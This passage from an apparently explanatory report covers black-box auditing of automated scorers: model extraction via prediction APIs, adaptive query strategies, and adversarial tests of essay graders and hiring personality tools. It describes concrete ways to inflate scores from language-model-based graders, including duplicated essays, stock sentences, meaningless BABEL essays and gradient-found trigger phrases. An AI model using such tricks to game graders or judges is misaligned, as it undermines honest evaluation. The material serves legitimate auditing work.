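pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a shift of 0.2 takes about 49 pairs, a shift of 0.1 takes 196 and a shift of 0.05 takes 784. (Walsh and Ivan chose their sample of 545 to estimate averages of this kind.) Careful choice of queries can't remove this cost in general. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a lower bound for noisy scores that holds even for auditors who choose each query after seeing the earlier results. The number of queries still has to grow with the variance of the noise divided by the square of the effect.

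### Why scores reveal more than decisions

Like rounded grades, accept-or-reject answers hide any change that doesn't cross a cut-off. To see how much more a numerical score reveals, consider a lender that calculates

*S* = 300 + 2 × income − debt

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 350. An auditor who knows that the score is linear in these two features, but not what the three numbers are, can find them with three applications:

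| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 340 | Reject |
| 40 | 20 | 360 | Approve |
| 30 | 30 | 330 | Reject |

Raising income by 10 adds 20 points, so its weight is 2. Raising debt by 10 removes 10 points, so its weight is −1. The constant is then 340 − 60 + 20 = 300. In general, a linear score on *d* features has *d* weights and a constant. Each query gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries recover the score exactly if each adds new information. If the third application had an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the auditor could not have found the weight of debt.

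From the decisions alone, the auditor learns only that the minimum income for an applicant with a debt of 20 is between 30 and 40. By repeatedly testing the midpoint, the auditor could place this minimum at 35, to within $100, with seven more applications. A second search, among applicants with a debt of 30, would place it at 40. The auditor would then know that $10,000 of debt cancels out $5,000 of income, but not how many points either is worth. A lender with weights of 4 and −2 and a suitably adjusted score cut-off would make all the same decisions.

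*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured this difference on logistic regression models, which convert a linear score into a probability with a known formula. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the formula to get the score, then solve for the weights as before. Recovering a model took 41 queries on average when it returned probabilities, and about 2,050 when it returned only the predicted class.

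Exact recovery requires scores without rounding or noise. If the lender rounded to the nearest 50, all three applications would score 350, and neither income nor debt would seem to matter. Finer rounding does less harm. In tests on models with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the method, but it still worked far better than using the predicted class alone.

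An auditor who has all the weights can calculate anyone's score without asking the lender, so the audit has nearly copied the model. Tramèr and colleagues present the method as an attack that lets a customer avoid paying for further predictions. At Google's 2016 prices, copying one of their logistic regression models would have cost less than ten cents. But an audit rarely needs every weight. The first and third applications are enough to show that debt affects the lender's score, no matter how many other features the score uses.

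Few essay graders compute a linear score from a short list of known features. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of tested inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters, so this method is unrealistic for auditing them, and the auditor has to go back to comparing pairs.

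### Explanations from the provider

An auditor needs fewer queries if the provider explains its decisions. Yadav and colleagues studied several kinds of explanation and found the most useful to be the counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. For the rejected applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, the nearest approved application has an income of 34 and a debt of 18. The changes, +4 and −2, are in the same proportion as the weights, 2 and −1. This always happens with a linear classifier, because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights determine that direction.

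Now suppose the lender also records the hour at which each person applied. If the counterfactual leaves the hour unchanged, the hour has zero weight and can't affect any decision. If the counterfactual changes the hour, the weight is not zero. One query is therefore enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses the hour, while random testing might take hundreds of pairs. The query doesn't show whether the effect is important, however, because the method would also detect a tiny weight that hardly ever changed a decision.

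An anchor is a weaker kind of explanation. It gives a range of inputs around the applicant's own that receive the same decision, such as incomes from 25 to 31 with debts from 20 to 30. A truthful provider can choose a range that adds nothing to what the decision already revealed. In this worst case, an audit needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε) queries, which grows with the number of features and is no better than without explanations. In an experiment with census data, however, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a model's weights to a given accuracy.

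For a decision tree, which sorts each input through a series of simple tests, the provider can reveal which tests the tree applied. With these explanations, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes in the worst case, but needed far fewer on average in experiments. One tree that predicted credit defaults had 1,030 nodes. Finding out that it used the borrower's sex took an average of 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing.

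These savings depend on the auditor knowing the class of model, such as linear classifiers. Suppose the lender penalised late-night applications, but only from people with incomes above 100. The counterfactual for someone with an income of 30 could leave the hour unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the hour never matters.

The results also assume that the provider is truthful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't detect a provider that uses a different model to answer all of the auditor's queries. False explanations of true decisions are easier to detect, but checking them can take more queries than they save. By the formula in *XAudit*, checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples. Random testing needs only 299 pairs to look for a feature that matters in 1% of them, so Yadav and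 colleagues recommend ignoring anchors when the provider is likely to lie. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that auditors who pool many explanations and check whether they are consistent can also need a very large number of queries, particularly when the inputs have many features.

### Choosing queries adaptively

The search for the lender's cut-off was adaptive, meaning each query depended on the earlier answers. A more general method is to track all the models that fit the answers so far and send inputs on which they disagree. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) developed the theory of such audits for fairness, including estimates that remain correct if the provider alters the model afterwards.

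Hartmann and colleagues use this idea to estimate how much better a system ranks inputs from one group than from another. They train two substitute models to match the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. They then query the inputs on which the two models differ most. In a test on a toxic-comment detector with a planted bias, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini scored biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748.

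The adaptive method's advantage was smaller for rougher estimates. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, it needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212. For roughly the first 100 queries, the adaptive method was less accurate. It also requires correct labels for the inputs and a lot of computing to retrain the substitutes. It is therefore most useful when queries are expensive and the auditor needs a precise answer.

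*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines how many queries an auditor can save by choosing them adaptively. Each query contains one person from every group, and the provider returns only the differences between the outputs. With two groups of loan applicants, the answer is +1 if the lender approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if both get the same decision. The two people may differ in any way, so the method measures gaps between groups, not the effect of altering an input.

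A bias probe is a function that predicts the answer for any such pair. The auditor starts with a class of candidate probes and draws pairs at random, but sends a pair to the provider only if the remaining candidates predict different answers for it. The auditor then discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, the auditor already knows it and saves a query.

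Ajarra and Basu prove a lower bound on the number of queries that depends on what they call the multi-star number, *s*. This is the size of the largest set of queries in which, for every query, some rival candidate differs from a single reference candidate on that query alone. If there are 100 such queries and the answers to 99 match the reference, the rival for the last query is still possible. To learn a probe that is wrong on at most a share ε of pairs, any auditor needs at least on the order of the smaller of *s* and 1/(2ε) queries. The bound can be higher if the class of candidates is complex in another sense. With ε = 0.01, 1/(2ε) is 50, and halving the tolerated error doubles it. When ε is below about 1/*s*, the number of queries their algorithm needs is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

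Adaptive choice therefore saves the most queries when one answer reveals many others. If a lender treats one unusual kind of applicant differently and its other decisions don't reveal this, the auditor can only keep testing, which again takes on the order of 1/ε queries, as in random testing. The bound applies to learning which pairs receive different treatment. An auditor who needs only the average gap can estimate it by random sampling, using on the order of 1/ε² queries per group, however complex the model is.

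The comparisons also expose less of the model than individual outputs would. Ajarra and Basu measure the exposure by how many candidate models the answers eliminate. If 20 of 1,000 equally likely models remain, the auditor has gained log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits, of information about the model. They also prove that finding a small set of these queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, though particular models may still be easy to identify. The model is also protected only if the provider returns nothing but comparisons, and an ordinary scoring system gives the auditor both scores.

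### Properties that queries cannot settle

Some questions would remain open even with unlimited queries. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if two models that give the same output for every input cannot differ in that property. Feature sensitivity is testable because two models that agree on every input also agree on which pairs of inputs receive different outputs.

Whether a company deleted a student's essays from its training data is not testable in this sense. Two graders could give identical scores to every possible essay even though only one was trained on that student's essays. The developer's intentions aren't testable either, because a grader that rewards length by accident can produce the same scores as one that rewards it by design.

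Whether a property can be tested also depends on what the system reports. Suppose two graders report only whole grades and always give the same essay the same grade. One adds 0.1 points for rare words but never lets the bonus move an essay into a higher grade, while the other ignores rare words. No number of queries can distinguish them. The auditor would need to see the unrounded scores or the code.

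## Tests of automated essay scoring

Automated essay graders have the longest record of tests with altered or invented inputs, and the concern behind those tests predates them. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt choice of words, from measurable stand-ins for them, such as the share of uncommon words. A grader that relies on stand-ins can score ordinary essays accurately but misjudge essays whose writers supply the stand-ins on purpose. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares relying on stand-ins to judging how well read people are by the bookshelves in their homes, when anyone can buy books just to fill the shelves.

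The results from before 2025 are out of date because companies have since revised their graders and newer language models have replaced many of the research models. The early tests are still useful because of their methods and because some of the tricks they used still work.

### The first contest

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has a grader called e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers also scored the essays. According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, the readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of the readers 65% of the time. The 65% doesn't measure e-rater's accuracy on ordinary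 essays, because the participants were trying to cause errors.

E-rater gave undeserved high scores more often than undeserved low ones. Some essays received a 6, the top score, from e-rater and very low scores from the human readers. These essays repeated whole paragraphs, or used key phrases from the question but agreed with its claim without analysing it. Walsh and Ivan also credit the study with showing that e-rater overvalued stock phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis".

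The contest compared e-rater's scores with those of human readers, but it did not compare scores for the same essay before and after an edit. It could therefore show that e-rater overrated an essay with repeated paragraphs, but not how many points the repetition added. ETS still treated repetition as a weakness. In a later chapter with the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters without an e-rater score.

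Students also tried similar tricks without being asked to. *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, from FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, describes a boy in Virginia whose school had a scoring system developed by ETS. He filled his opening paragraph by repeating the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked", and the essay got a 4, the highest score available. The essay had seven other paragraphs, so the anecdote shows that the repetition didn't prevent a top score, but not that it raised the score.

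### Essays with no meaning

In 2014 Perelman, a retired MIT writing teacher, and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that writes meaningless essays from one to three keywords. They met once a week for four weeks and worked mainly from ETS's published description of e-rater. According to that description, e-rater scored vocabulary by how rare and how long the words were, and scored development and organisation by the number and average length of an essay's sections. BABEL's essays contain many rare, long words and many long sections. One essay that got a 6 contains the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil".

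Perelman reports high scores from all four graders the group could access. Pearson, another testing company, had earlier refused access to its grader. Its vice president said this was because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". The group paid for practice tests on an ETS website to get access to e-rater. BABEL normally generated essays of about 500 words, but e-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

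He submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with one essay arguing a position and one analysing somebody else's argument. The pairs' scores ranged from 4-4 to 6-6 on the six-point scale, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. The test didn't need original essays for comparison, because people can roughly agree on what score a meaningless essay deserves. It is strong evidence of overstability, because e-rater gave high scores to essays with no relevant content.

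Perelman's test is weaker evidence about which surface feature raised the scores. He emphasises length, and 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, but he doesn't give the lengths of the other 22. If most of those were also close to 1,000 words, length can't explain why they scored lower. The essays were also full of rare words, and he didn't vary the two features separately. In the same year, ETS researchers tried something closer to a controlled edit. They replaced 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer ones and found only a modest gain in scores.

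The practice site also differed from the real GRE, where both e-rater and a trained person scored each essay. If the two scores were close, the test taker received their average. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay, and the test taker received the average of the two human scores. A human scorer would probably have given a BABEL essay a low score. Smaller errors are harder to catch this way, because e-rater's score may be half a point too high and still be close enough to the human score for the two to be averaged.

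Some score differences between real groups of test takers may have had a similar cause. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did. The researchers offered one possible explanation, which they hadn't tested, that coaching schools there had students memorise long, grammatical passages that e-rater would reward but human raters would recognise as somewhat off topic.

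ETS responded to BABEL in 2018 with a detector that flags its essays. Perelman replied that the detector was unnecessary because students can't run BABEL in an exam room, though they can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. He also noted that in ETS's own study, the updated e-rater gave BABEL essays mostly 3s and 4s on two sets of questions. On another set, about three-quarters of 20,000 essays got a 5, and on one set that he thinks came from an English-language test, nearly all did. If this account, which comes from the study's critic, is right, ETS had added a way to detect nonsense from one source but e-rater still gave nonsense high scores. The detector might be enough for an exam board that sends every flagged essay to a person, but it wouldn't help with nonsense from another source.

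### The same edits, different graders

BABEL was used on a few commercial products, but Kabra and colleagues wanted a standard set of tests that anyone could run on any grader. They altered 2,600 answers from ASAP, a public collection of high-school students' essays on eight questions, and scored them with five research and open-source graders. Some edits added song lyrics, political speeches, encyclopedia sentences or false statements, while others deleted sentences or damaged the grammar. The edits changed up to a quarter of the answer's length.

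EASE, an open-source system that uses features its developers chose by hand, raised the scores of 82% of altered answers on average, while LSTM-MoT, a neural network that learns its own features from scored essays, raised the scores of only 7%. A third system, which compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, raised the scores of about half of the answers after additions and lowered the other half, often by a lot. The paper's abstract describes the models as highly overstable and states that unrelated content raises scores on average. That conclusion doesn't fit LSTM-MoT, which lowered the scores of 91% of answers with added material, by an average of 27% of the scale.

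The graders all failed to distinguish relevant additions from irrelevant ones. Adding lyrics or speeches had much the same effect on scores as adding sentences about the question's topic. The graders scored added facts somewhat higher than added falsehoods, but EASE and the example-based system still raised the scores of about half of the answers with added falsehoods.

Kabra and colleagues also ran BABEL essays through all five models. A grader built on BERT, an early language model from Google, gave them between 87% and 97% of the available points above the minimum, depending on the question. SkipFlow, designed to track how ideas connect across an essay, gave them 20% to 40%. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the models awarded at least 60%, but in their table only two of the five did so on all eight questions, and EASE did so on seven.

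### Overstable and oversensitive at once

A year later, Singla and colleagues used the same essays to study why graders fail in this way. They tested SkipFlow, the example-based system and a BERT-based grader of their own. They estimated how much each word contributed to an essay's score, then deleted the words that contributed least. The BERT-based grader kept at least 95% of its agreement with human scores when essays lost a quarter of their words. The example-based system's scores changed by less than 1% when essays lost 40% of their words, although the remaining text was often ungrammatical.

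These deletions were a worst case. When earlier researchers removed a similar share of words from essays for the same system without this guidance, scores fell by 20%. An auditor who deleted words at random could therefore have concluded that the grader was reasonably sensitive to the text.

Adding false statements also barely changed the scores. In one essay marked out of 30, a falsehood added at the beginning changed the three scores from 24, 18 and 21 to 25, 18 and 22. However, the graders were oversensitive to a few words. Besides "loyalty gratitude friendship", the researchers found "grandkids auditory auditory", which lowered 97% of SkipFlow's scores on another question, by an average of 30% of the scale. Many of the phrases also changed scores on questions other than the one used to find them.

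Singla and colleagues found these phrases using the models' gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the output. This requires white-box access, so an outsider with a limited number of queries might never find them. But once someone has found a phrase, anyone can test it with two queries or write it in an exam.

The study also partly conflicts with Perelman's advice about what raises scores in these systems. Showy words like those BABEL produces, such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity", lowered the estimated score, while "celebration" and "demonstration" raised it. Rare words apparently raised scores from e-rater but lowered them from these models. There were exceptions, since many of the phrases that shifted scores most contained archaic or foreign words.

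*Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, a 2020 study by Ding and colleagues, showed that automated graders of short factual answers could give credit to strings of meaningless characters. Here too the auditor knows the right score in advance. Kabra and colleagues objected that random strings don't resemble what a real test taker would try. That is true of most strings, but a student who doesn't know the answer has nothing to lose by typing something, and a system that sometimes accepts gibberish isn't always checking the answer's content.

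### Duplicating an essay in 2025

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, revisited the old trick of repetition. Both work for ETS, but they tested a research model, not e-rater. They trained DeBERTa, an existing language model that turns text into numbers, to predict human scores on 15,528 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. On another 10,356 essays, its agreement with human raters was 0.87 by quadratic weighted kappa, which is good by the field's usual standard. This version of Cohen's kappa counts a three-point disagreement nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

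Pasting a second copy of an essay after the first raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on the scale from 1 to 6. A third copy brought the gain to 1.28. Nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point after rounding, and very few lost anything. The effect depended on how good the essay was to begin with:

| Score from human raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
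| Average gain, two copies | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Average gain, three copies | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Essays that scored 6 had almost no room to improve, which probably explains the small gains in the last column. The largest gains came in the middle of the scale, where Ravindran and Choi note that many decisions depend on whether a student is adequate or proficient.

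Vocabulary had a much smaller effect on scores. Adding ten random words from a list of the 100 most typical of high-scoring essays to the end of each essay lowered scores by 0.09 points on average. Adding ten words typical of low-scoring essays, mostly misspellings, lowered them by 0.13. Because the two results are so close, the drops probably came almost entirely from having stray words at the end, rather than from which words they were. A paragraph of impressive-sounding nonsense lowered scores by 0.05.

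This grader may still have trigger words like those Singla and colleagues found. Ravindran and Choi picked words by how often they occurred in good essays, as a student or an outside auditor could, whereas Singla and colleagues searched for the words that would do the most damage to a particular model. A grader that passes the first kind of test can easily fail the second.

Two further edits tested whether the model used the order of the text. Scrambling all the words lowered scores by 2.10 points on average, and by over 4 points for the best essays, so this model was clearly not just counting words. Rearranging the blocks of text between line breaks lowered scores by only 0.06 points. This second result looks like overstability, and the researchers suggest that the model may be largely insensitive to the order of the argument. However, an essay typed as a single block would have been unchanged,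 and some essays make nearly as much sense with two paragraphs swapped. To confirm their suggestion, the researchers would have to shuffle individual sentences and ask people to score the results.

The study tested one model on one collection of essays, with one example of the nonsense paragraph, and its authors call it preliminary. They also point out that software can easily detect a duplicated essay. A live exam would probably have such a check, as e-rater has had for years, but the check wouldn't remove the fault that the test exposes. If adding a second copy raises a score by nearly a point, the model presumably gives long essays some credit for their length, and a student who pads an essay with new sentences would get past a repetition filter.

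### The teamwork test in 2026

Walsh and Ivan made exactly the same edit to answers for their company's teamwork test and got the opposite result. Their grader works in two stages. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family first judge whether an answer shows particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a regression then weights those features to predict the score a human rater would give. Here are the main results for the 545 answers, scored from 1 to 5:

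| Edit | Mean score | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters corrupted | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters corrupted | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% of characters corrupted | 1.70 | −1.28 |
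| Rewritten at grade level 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at grade level 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The *d* in this table differs from the *d_z* of the earlier examples, although Walsh and Ivan call it a paired effect size. Dividing the mean change by the spread of scores between answers closely reproduces their figures. For duplication, −0.29 points divided by about 1.15 is −0.25. A *d* of −0.24 therefore means scores fell on average by about a quarter of the usual spread.

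Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer on average but had no measurable effect on the mean score, which is good evidence that the grader doesn't reward length itself. The 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.08 to 0.09, or about a tenth of a point either way, so the lack of a measurable effect isn't just due to too little data.

The stock sentence raised scores by an average of 0.17 points, and some of that gain may be deserved. Weak answers probably gained more than the average. Adding the sentence reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, while the two kinds of padding that had no effect on the mean left it at about 1.15. Scores would bunch together like this if the sentence raised the scores of poor answers and did little for good ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, though a candidate could memorise several, and they say that future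 work should test others, alone and in combination.

Spelling had little effect on the scores. Corrupting 30% of the characters lowered the average by only 0.13 points, although a person can barely read text that corrupted. The average dropped steeply, from 2.80 to 2.24, when corruption rose from 35% to 40% and the answers became hard to tell from random strings.

In this series, answers with 10% of their characters corrupted scored 0.10 points higher than the originals, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Misspellings are unlikely to improve an answer about teamwork, so the increase probably comes from some mixture of chance, the number of comparisons and random variation in the grader. Walsh and Ivan didn't score unaltered answers twice, which would have measured that variation. Other shifts of about a tenth of a point in the table are suspect for the same reasons.

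The rewrite at grade level 13.2 gained 0.11 points, and scores generally rose with complexity. From the simplest version to the most complex, the six sets of rewrites averaged 2.89, 3.00, 3.05, 3.10, 3.08 and 3.22. Walsh and Ivan stress that versions up to about six grade levels apart received similar scores. Across the full range of ten levels, the gap was 0.33 points, slightly more than the effect of duplication. Between levels 7.6 and 13.2, where the lengths were nearly equal, the gap was 0.12. The grader may therefore score complex English slightly higher. The difference is too small to matter for most answers, but it might matter for a person who answers 30 questions in a row.

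The mismatched answers test whether the score changes when it should. Answers to a question about a different skill scored 1.42 points lower on average, and 35% of them got the minimum score of 1, compared with 3.7% of the originals. Answers to another question about the same skill scored 0.73 points lower, and 13% got the minimum. Mismatched answers thus changed scores far more than padding or plain wording did, as they should with a valid grader. It is harder to say whether scores fell enough, because no human raters scored the mismatched answers, but an average of 2.38 for answers to the wrong question seems generous unless many of them were general enough to fit both questions.

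This is one of the more complete published tests of a grader, but it is a vendor's test of its own product. Walsh and Ivan chose the edits, the sample and the statistics, though they published the unfavourable result about stock sentences. Their study covers one system and one low-stakes test. Apart from counts of minimum scores, it reports only averages, so readers can't tell how many individual answers changed by a point or more. About 80% of the students were native or near-native speakers of English. An outside auditor might start with the other students, because an effect of spelling or reading level would matter most for them.

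### Why duplication helped one grader and hurt the other

Both graders agreed well with human raters on ordinary answers, so that agreement didn't predict how either would respond to an answer repeated in full. The edit doesn't explain the difference between them, because both studies appended a second copy of the whole text. The choice of essays doesn't explain it either. Walsh and Ivan spread their sample evenly over the scale, but Ravindran and Choi's average gain would still have been 0.80 if they had given equal weight to each of the six human scores.

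The architecture is the most plausible explanation. Ravindran and Choi trained their whole model to predict human scores from the text, so it could use length wherever that helped the prediction. Walsh and Ivan's regression uses only the features that the language models output. Duplicating an answer that suggests one way to resolve a conflict doesn't add a second way. The copy may lower the score by making the answer less clear, which is how Walsh and Ivan interpret the drop.

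The results from Kabra and colleagues support this explanation indirectly. Their five graders scored the same essays with the same edits, and one grader raised the scores of most altered answers while another lowered nearly all of them. Differences between systems can therefore reverse an edit's effect on scores, even when the construct and the texts stay the same. But the systems and most of the edits were different from those discussed here, so these results show only that architecture could be responsible.

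The construct being measured may have contributed. Raters of a teamwork test may care less about length than raters of argumentative essays, which would make a model trained on the teamwork scores less likely to reward length. Walsh and Ivan don't report how strongly their human ratings correlate with length.

The length of the answers is another possible explanation. Doubled answers on the teamwork test averaged only 107 words, while the model may score a doubled school essay as the work of a student who had much more to say. Ravindran and Choi's model could process more than 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest original essay had 1,902, so the extra copies were not cut off.

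The studies' results for added phrases are easier to reconcile because the added text differed. Ravindran and Choi added an abstract paragraph unrelated to any question, while Walsh and Ivan added a stock sentence describing behaviour that their test is supposed to reward. The two graders could have responded alike if given the same text.

Separating the effects of architecture and construct would take two more graders: a DeBERTa model trained on the teamwork ratings, and a two-stage system like Walsh and Ivan's but built for the argumentative essays. If duplication raised scores from both DeBERTa models but from neither two-stage system, the architecture would be responsible. If it raised scores on the essays but not on the teamwork answers with both types of grader, the cause would be the construct or the length of the answers. The researchers could then separate those two causes by comparing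 short and long answers to the same questions.

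## Audits of scores used in hiring

An outsider can sometimes test a hiring tool by buying a subscription. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal done this way. It is one of the most complete published audits of its kind. The tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021, and either product may behave differently now.

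Humantic AI and Crystal both predict four personality traits from a person's résumé or LinkedIn profile. The traits come from a model called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI scores each trait from 0 to 10, while Crystal divides 100 points among the four. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, a better-studied set of traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Employers can rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal personality, although DiSC's website advises against using its scores to screen applicants.

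Rhea and colleagues tested assumptions that the vendors' own products relied on, not whether personality predicts success at work or can be measured at all. For example, both products let an employer compare an applicant scored from a résumé with another scored from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the two sources give the same person similar scores. Testing these assumptions made the audit harder for the vendors to dismiss, because they couldn't easily argue that such differences in input should affect the scores.

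### Paired résumés

The auditors recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40, with an average age of 26. Of these, 89 supplied a résumé, 92 a LinkedIn address and 32 a Twitter account, and the participants received their personality profiles in return. Nine months of access to Humantic AI cost $2,250, and the Crystal subscriptions cost $754.

For each condition that should not affect the score, the auditors prepared two versions of every input and compared their scores. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.90 and considered 0.95 desirable. Neither threshold is especially strict. If scores are normally distributed and an employer shortlists the top quarter of applicants, about 22% of the shortlist would change at a correlation of 0.90, and about 15% at 0.95. The auditors also tested whether the typical score rose or fell, and corrected for the number of tests.

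### The near-blank résumés

Early in the audit, the researchers noticed that Humantic AI often gave identical scores to a LinkedIn profile and to a résumé containing that profile's address. They suspected that the software was scoring the profile instead of the résumé. To check, they submitted résumés containing a LinkedIn address and an email address, then submitted PDFs that were blank except for the same email address.

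Humantic AI gave the near-blank pages the same personality scores. It also displayed names, photographs and job histories that appeared on LinkedIn but not in the PDFs. The software had stored a link between the email address and the LinkedIn profile, and it reused that link whenever a new résumé contained the same address, no matter how different the résumé was.

Humantic AI wrongly linked one participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a reference listed on the participant's résumé. If the reference later applied for a job through the same product, the software would presumably have scored them from the participant's profile. Submitting a résumé with the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" also changed the scores of the linked LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI offered an opt-out form, but it didn't seem to work.

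An audit with altered inputs normally assumes that a score depends only on the input, but this discovery showed that in Humantic AI one query could change the result of another. An edited résumé with an email address might have received the stored profile's scores, so the edit would have appeared to have no effect. Participants' real email addresses could also have become linked to altered résumés. The auditors therefore removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and social-media links from the résumés they used in later Humantic AI experiments. They saw no such linkage in Crystal.

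The auditors scored the original résumés at the same time as the LinkedIn profiles but scored the stripped résumés about four months later. Any difference in scores between the stripped résumés and the profiles could therefore be due to the source, the delay, or both.

### What changed the scores

The table gives the range of rank correlations across the traits that each product scores.

| Difference between the two versions | Crystal | Humantic AI |
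|---|---|---|
| None, scored twice in a row | 1.00 | Above 0.999 |
| None, scored a month apart | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |

For Crystal, the file formats were PDF and plain text. The correlation between PDF and plain-text scores fell below the 0.90 minimum for two of the four traits, dominance and influence. At a correlation of 0.82, changing the file format would change about 30% of a shortlist made up of the top quarter. Crystal's scores formed two clusters, and some participants' steadiness and conscientiousness scores moved from one cluster to the other. Because the four scores must add up to 100, a change in one trait also forces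 changes in the others, so the four correlations are not independent.

File format did not significantly shift Crystal's typical scores. Rhea and colleagues report no significant shift in any of their Crystal comparisons, but one of their tables gives a *p*-value of 0.0012 for the difference in influence scores between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, which is significant even at their strictest threshold of 0.0025.

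An update to Crystal in the four months between the PDF and plain-text runs could have caused the difference, though this is unlikely. The audit also doesn't show whether the file format itself affected the scoring model or the software extracted different text from the PDF.

Adding a LinkedIn address to the top of stripped résumés had a much larger effect on their Humantic AI scores. For extraversion, the correlation between scores with and without the address was only 0.08, so shortlists based on the two versions would overlap barely more than random lists. Typical scores also changed significantly for seven of the nine traits. The median extraversion score rose from 4.14 to 6.38, close to the LinkedIn profiles' own median of 6.44.

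This supports the suspicion that Humantic AI scored the profile instead of the résumé. For all nine traits, the résumés' scores also correlated more strongly with the profiles' scores after the auditors added the address. The correlations were still well below 1, but the auditors had scored the profiles about four months earlier, and participants may have edited them in between.

Rhea and colleagues list time as a possible confound in this experiment. They write in the main text that they scored the two résumé versions about four months apart, but their appendix and list of dates show a gap of about two weeks. Changes to the software are unlikely to explain the result. The auditors scored the same stripped résumés in March and again in late April, before and after the test with the added LinkedIn address, and those scores had correlations of at least 0.96. A better objection is that the content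 may have differed, because participants had supplied their résumés months earlier and their LinkedIn profiles may have included newer jobs.

The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is easier to interpret for Crystal, because the auditors scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the résumés, and Crystal always gave the same résumé the same score. The correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 between the two sets of scores therefore reflect the difference between the sources. They show that an employer should not rank one applicant's résumé score against another's LinkedIn score. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a surface feature, because people write different things on LinkedIn than on a résumé.

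For Humantic AI, the auditors avoided the four-month gap by using the original résumés, which raised the correlations to between 0.18 and 0.71. But 57 of those 84 résumés referred to LinkedIn, so the software was probably scoring some profiles twice. Among the other 27, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. With so few people, each of these figures is uncertain by nearly 0.4 in either direction, but no trait had a correlation close to 0.90 in any of the three comparisons.

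Scores from LinkedIn profiles also changed over 7 to 10 months, though the audit can't separate the effects of profile updates from those of software updates. By contrast, Humantic AI's scores for 21 Twitter accounts were identical after 7 to 9 months, possibly because the product had stored its earlier results.

### The vendor notices

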